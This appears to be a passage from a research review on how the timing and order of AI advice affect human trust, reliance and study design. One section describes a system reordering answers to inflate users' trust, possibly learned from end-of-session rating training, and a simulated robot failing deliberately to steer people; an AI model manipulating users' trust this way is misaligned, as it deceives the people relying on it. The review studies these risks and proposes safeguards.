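People also have to recognize a mistake before it can affect their trust. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) compared people who saw a system's correct answers first with people who saw its wrong answers first. The order affected trust only among people who already knew something about the subject.

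### Recovering from an error

Trust in a language model can take a while to recover after an error. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, people rated how reliable that answer was and how much they trusted the model overall. Trust fell immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. Some difference is expected, because a correct fourth answer is reliable even if the third was wrong, while trust in the model reasonably depends on both.

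The study tested three ways to help trust recover: confidence scores, explanations of the system's capabilities, and a chance for users to give feedback and exercise some control. Recovery was equally slow with all three. But only about 23 people tried each one, so the study could have missed a modest difference. It also had no group that saw the error late, so it can't show whether an early error is worse.

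A loss of trust matters most when the AI is usually better than the person. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that after people trusted an AI prediction that was further off than their own would have been, they trusted the AI less on the next task and made less accurate predictions. Over the whole experiment, however, trust and performance generally rose as people saw the outcomes. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis and need further testing.

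Each new failure isn't necessarily more damaging than the last. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), whether a robot's failure came earlier or later in the series did not significantly predict how intelligent people thought the robot was, after controlling for their rating before that failure. When most alerts are false, the overall rate of false alarms probably matters more than where any one of them falls in the sequence.

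### Could a system order its answers to gain trust?

Freel and colleagues warn that a system could take advantage of recency by giving its weaker answers first and its best ones last. In the ten-case example, moving the error from last place to first raises final trust from 0.75 to 0.92 without making the AI any more accurate. A system could learn to save its strongest answers for last without anyone planning it, if a developer trained it to get high ratings at the end of each session.

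The paper lists several designs that deserve scrutiny, such as showing answers out of chronological order, ending with a confident summary and hiding past mistakes. It recommends time stamps, chronological display by default and logs that nobody can secretly alter. These are precautions against a possible risk, because the experiment did not test a system that reordered its answers to manipulate people.

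The trick would also be hard to carry out precisely. A system that could identify its wrong answers could correct them, so in practice it would have to sort its answers by confidence, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. The benefit may be brief. Under the simple rule, the lead of 0.17 in final trust shrinks to about 0.02 after ten more cases with the same outcomes. The lead could still last long enough to influence a customer who decides at the end of a session whether to pay for a subscription.

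Putting weak answers first could also drive people away before they reach the good ones. A company that wants both continued use and high final ratings might do better to put its weakest answers in the middle. In Luebbers and colleagues' experiment, failures in the middle left final trust about as high as failures at the start.

There are good reasons to reorder outputs too, such as showing a doctor the most urgent cases first. Where the right answers eventually become known, software could display a running count of the AI's successes and errors. The count would be the same whatever order they came in, so people could check their impression of the AI's accuracy against it.

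### Should new users start with easy cases?

Starting with easy cases makes an early error less likely, so fewer new users may abandon a good system before seeing what it can do. A related approach is to start with tasks where failure would do little harm. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. People could let the robot pick up each object or step in and do it themselves.

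The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but nothing if the person stepped in. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, 4 if it dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass. One version of the robot did not account for trust and started with the glass. The other used a model of trust based on data from 222 people, and moved the bottles first and the glass last.

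Both versions of the robot always succeeded in this experiment, so people lost points whenever they stepped in. Among 201 online participants, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass, and their teams scored significantly higher. The trust-aware version also did better in a test with 20 people and a real robot. Chen and colleagues found that a success raised trust more when it came early, which fits the idea that people learn less from each outcome as they gain experience.

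The best order was different when the robot didn't deserve much trust. The researchers simulated a robot that failed with the glass 90% of the time. A policy that maximized trust started with the glass, because people were most likely to step in then, and if they didn't, the failure would reduce their trust by less. A policy that maximized the team's score sometimes dropped bottles on purpose, so that an overly trusting person would step in when the robot reached for the glass. It averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for the policy that maximized trust. A robot with a screen could display a warning about the glass instead of making deliberate mistakes.

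Easy cases can create the same unearned trust. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and a new user sees 20 easy cases first. If the user's trust matches the AI's success rate so far, it will average 98% when the hard cases begin and about 93% after seven of them. If trust instead moves a fifth of the way towards 100% after each correct answer and towards 0% after each error, it will average about 84% after those seven cases. Slower updating limits how much a single late error lowers trust, but it also leaves people overconfident for longer when the cases get harder.

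Practice cases could avoid this problem if they included the usual mix of easy and hard ones. A radiologist might work through old images with known diagnoses, where the AI's mistakes would be easy to recognize and couldn't harm a patient. If the radiologist finished the whole set before deciding how to use the AI, an error on the first image wouldn't cut the trial short.

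## How are these effects studied, and how far can the studies be trusted?

Most of the evidence on timing comes from short experiments with invented tasks. These can show that a change in timing altered people's decisions, but they often can't show which part of the change mattered or whether the effect would last. Workplace records are more realistic, but the messages in them usually differ in content as well as timing.

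Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials in which people made decisions with help from an algorithm. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. An AI tool did the search and first sorting, and one researcher checked the results, so these counts are approximate.

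### Recording a first answer

The judge-advisor experiment is the standard way to measure how much advice influences someone. People give an estimate, see the advice and then give a final estimate, because calculating the weight of advice requires both estimates.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) used this design in an online game where 69 people made forecasts for a city. When two AIs advised them, people gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight. In some rounds, they had to take an extra step to get one AI's advice, and some didn't try while others tried but failed. An experiment that always displays advice shows how people use it, but not whether they would have obtained it themselves.

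When everyone in a judge-advisor experiment answers before seeing the advice, researchers can't tell what people would have done if they had seen it from the start. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to see the advice immediately (a one-step workflow) or after giving a first answer (a two-step workflow). Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the two-step group both waits for the advice and commits to an answer, so the comparison measures the combined effect. Adding a group that waits for the advice without recording an answer would help to separate the effects of delay and commitment.

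Reliance is harder to compare than accuracy, because researchers can count switches to the AI's answer only in the two-step group. Asking for a first answer can also affect the final one, since people may defend their first answer or treat a match with the AI as confirmation. One participant in *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reported deciding immediately whenever the two answers matched.

Researchers can get unaided answers for both workflows, without asking for one just before the advice, by having everyone judge the cases alone in an earlier session. Guo and colleagues describe this design, and *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used it in four experiments with 131 people. But people may remember their earlier answers or improve with practice, so the study also needs a group that judges the cases twice without AI.

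### Thinking aloud and simulated AIs

The physicians in the *Management Science* experiment thought aloud, describing their reasoning as they worked. This method lets researchers hear whether a doctor examined the AI's advice or simply accepted it. But people can't report influences they don't notice, which may include anchoring. Talking may also make them more careful than usual. If so, making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice could help them more or less than it helps doctors who work in silence.

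In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person plays the part of the AI. Yan and Gurkan ran their chatbot this way, which let them control exactly what it posted and when, without building software that could follow a conversation.

Researchers also use the term for software that displays answers they prepared in advance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used such software in a task where people predicted which university students would drop out. Real models could easily get more than 95% of these predictions right, which would have given people little reason to use their own judgment. The researchers therefore made the simulated AI wrong about four randomly chosen students out of 15.

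Real AI mistakes are rarely random. A model is more likely to fail on an ambiguous case, where people may struggle too, while a random mistake can fall on an easy one. Experiments with random mistakes may therefore overstate how well people catch errors in practice. They may also understate it, because random mistakes give people no pattern to learn, while someone who uses a real system for months may discover its weak spots.

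Participants also have to believe that the simulated AI is real. Peters and Scharlau excluded computer science students from their laboratory experiments because the cover story was less likely to convince them. This was sensible, but it excluded people who may be unusually good at judging AI advice.

An AI that is right 95% of the time would make only one or two mistakes over 28 decisions, too few to show how a person handles bad advice. Researchers can add more mistakes, but people who see them often may become warier than users of an accurate system would be.

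### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Agreement includes the cases where people already had the AI's answer. If people keep any answer that the AI agrees with, then:

agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

The match rate is how often a person's first answer is the same as the AI's. Suppose one doctor has a match rate of 90% and never switches to the AI's answer. Another has a match rate of 60% and switches in half of the remaining cases. Their agreement rates are 90% and 80%, so the first doctor looks more reliant on the AI even though it never influenced that doctor's answers.

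In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, and those who answered before seeing its advice switched to its answer in 35% of disagreements. These averages imply that people's own answers would have matched the AI's about 59% of the time, so roughly four-fifths of the agreement would have occurred without any persuasion.

Agreement also hides whether people followed the right advice. Suppose two groups answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them:

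| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Correct final answers | 68% | 92% |

Both groups agree with the AI equally often, but Group B makes far better decisions. Researchers can see this difference only if they analyze responses to right and wrong advice separately.

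### What people say and what they do

Spillner and colleagues randomly assigned people to a one-step or two-step workflow, with or without explanations from the AI. After judging all 15 students, the 298 participants who finished rated their trust in the AI. Trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with agreement, accounting for about 6% of the variation. It had the same correlation with switching to the AI's answer, so the weak correlation isn't just a result of people's first judgments already matching the AI's.

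Trust ratings also did not always match how often people followed wrong advice. Among people who saw no explanations, average trust was 3.20 out of 5 in the two-step workflow and 3.25 in the one-step workflow. With explanations, it was 3.34 and 3.09. People in the two-step workflow followed wrong advice more often, with or without explanations. A researcher who looked only at the trust ratings of people without explanations would have missed this increase in over-reliance.

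This result is a clear exception to the usual finding that people follow an AI less when they judge first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but everyone saw the same four wrong answers, and four different ones might have produced a different result. Participants also had nothing at stake.

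Peters and Scharlau expected trust to fall when they made their simulated AI less accurate partway through the experiment, but people reported more trust and less distrust afterwards. Trust ratings may also depend on who takes part. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), changing the workflow had no significant effect on trust in the AI, but people who were generally more inclined to trust gave it higher ratings.

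### Team games, logs and hospital records

Simulated missions, such as the search-and-rescue games in DARPA's ASIST program, let researchers record every move and message. But when an adviser sends messages in response to a team's problems, it's hard to separate the effects of the messages from those of the problems. Researchers could reduce this difficulty by having the adviser withhold a random share of its messages, then comparing what happens when a message is sent with what happens when one is withheld.

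Field logs have a similar weakness. In JetBrains' study of programmers, for example, the assistant offered different kinds of help at different stages of the work. Logs also contain little information about people who have stopped using the tool.

Before-and-after hospital studies measure what happens to real patients, but other changes can affect the results. Wang and Baiocchi point out that staff gain experience, the mix of patients shifts and resources become scarcer. Suppose a hospital's death rate falls from 10% to 9% after it introduces an alert, but would have fallen to 9.5% anyway. A simple comparison would make the alert's benefit look twice as large as it is.

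A hospital group can reduce this risk with a stepped-wedge trial, in which its hospitals introduce the alert in a random order. The hospitals still waiting show how death rates are changing without the alert. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 2 of the 11 trials that randomized whole groups of decision-makers used this design.

### Randomizing every possible moment

Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial in 2015 for health apps that send people messages during the day. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the method with HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to move more:

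1. Researchers choose the moments when a message might help. For HeartSteps, each person set five times a day, around events such as lunch and the evening commute.
2. At each moment, the app checks whether a message would be appropriate. HeartSteps sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving or was already walking.
3. If a message is appropriate, the app chooses at random whether to send one. HeartSteps had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a brief movement and a 40% chance of sending nothing.
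4. The app measures what happens next, even if it sent nothing. HeartSteps counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.
5. Researchers compare the moments with and without a message.

A single person can contribute hundreds of comparisons this way. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports results for 44 adults over six weeks. A suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 14%, or 35 steps, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Someone who walks after a message may also walk less later, so a short-term effect may not last.

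The moments without a message are essential for comparison. Suppose a writing assistant finds 400 mistakes, half just after the writer saves and half while the writer is mid-sentence. Each time, it chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to show a message. The table shows how often the writer fixes the mistake within ten minutes.

| | With a message | Without a message | Effect of the message |
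|---|---|---|---|
| After saving | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Mid-sentence | 45% | 20% | +25 points |

The assistant's messages made more difference in mid-sentence than after saving, when the writer was likely to fix the mistakes even without a message. An ordinary log would make the messages after saving look more effective, because it would contain only the messages the assistant sent. Even this trial doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing, because the mistakes found in mid-sentence may be of a different kind from those found after saving. To isolate it, the assistant would have to randomly delay some of its messages about the same kinds of mistake.

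A large micro-randomized trial can also show that messages fail to change behavior, even when they increase app use. In Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, an app for people with high blood pressure made 187,517 random choices, across 287 people, about whether to send a message. Messages about exercise had almost no effect on steps in the next hour. Messages about diet nearly doubled app use in the next hour, but people didn't report choosing more low-sodium food, so measuring only app use would have made the diet messages look successful.

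*Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) randomized content and timing separately. Each day for 60 days, the software chose one of six kinds of supportive text message, or none, and one of three time windows, and it asked for a mood rating three hours later. No kind of message raised average mood by more than 0.06 points on a nine-point scale.

People assigned to the latest time window reported slightly better moods. Figueroa and colleagues describe afternoon messages as more effective in their abstract, but in their analysis they attribute the higher ratings to the time of day, not to the messages. They could separate the two effects because some days had no message.

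Researchers have also begun to use the method with AI. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practiced with simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, with a median of seven choices per student. Students rated AI feedback combined with detailed reflection 5.90 out of 7, and general reflection without feedback 4.61.

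However, students who had received the top-rated activity used strong questions, one of the four skills the researchers measured, less in their next session. That result could be due to chance, because there were several activities and skills to compare. The ratings are also uncertain, because students gave them after only 91 of 171 sessions. The trial varied the content of the feedback but not its timing, since students chose when to practice.

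### What short studies miss

People's response to an AI can change as they get used to it, but only 19% of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined this. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomized trial with 93 participants, suggests that such messages may help people walk more, but less so as the trial goes on.

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing an AI's advice for the first time from the effect of having become used to it. Suppose doctors with different histories all judge their hundredth case:

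| Doctor's experience with the AI | Accuracy on case 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Has it for the first time on this case | 80% |
| Has had it on every case, including this one | 76% |
| Had it on every case until this one | 67% |

The AI's immediate benefit is 10 points, but habituation reduces it to 6. Doctors who lose the AI are 3 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that using it has weakened their own skill. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these effects by randomly assigning people to have the AI always, never, only after a certain point, or only until a certain point.

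Micro-randomized trials, which randomize each case separately, can give misleading results when the effect of advice depends on how often people have already received it. Suppose advice raises agreement with the AI by 20 percentage points when people first see it, and by another 20 once they have had it on every case. If the extra effect grows in proportion to the share of past cases with advice, a trial that shows advice on a random half of cases will find an increase of about 30 points. A hospital that then showed advice on every case would see an increase of 40. The trial's results therefore apply most directly to systems that give advice about as often as the trial did.

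### A study that could isolate timing

Suppose researchers want to know when a programming assistant should report a possible bug. They could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Timing:** When the assistant finds a possible bug, it writes a warning immediately and saves it. It then randomly chooses to show the warning now, at the next breakpoint, at the end of the task or never.
2. **Content:** The assistant also randomly chooses whether the warning only points to the suspicious code or proposes a correction.
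3. **Frequency:** Each programmer is randomly assigned to see warnings about either a quarter or three-quarters of the possible bugs. This has to differ between people, because earlier warnings affect how a person responds to later ones.
4. **Accuracy:** Half of the programmers get a stronger AI and half a weaker one, chosen at random. Both make their own natural mistakes, and experts check every warning afterwards.
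5. **Habituation:** Some programmers start using the assistant late, some lose it early and some never have it.

The main outcome should be whether the code is correct at a fixed time after the assistant found the problem. If the clock started when the warning appeared, the study would ignore the time lost by waiting. Researchers should also count every warning under its assigned time, even if the programmer fixed the bug before seeing it. The assistant should report dangerous bugs immediately, and researchers should leave those bugs out of the comparison.

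Even a large study would have trouble measuring responses to wrong warnings. If 30 programmers worked with the stronger AI and frequent warnings, and each had 100 possible bugs, each of the three display times would get about 750 warnings. If 10% were wrong, each time would have 675 right warnings and 75 wrong ones. If programmers followed about half of the warnings, the margin of error for a difference between two times would be about 5 percentage points for right warnings and 16 for wrong ones. The real margins would be wider, because responses from the same person aren't independent. Combining the groups with frequent and rare warnings would narrow the margins, but the result would be hard to interpret if the best time to show a warning depends on how often warnings appear.
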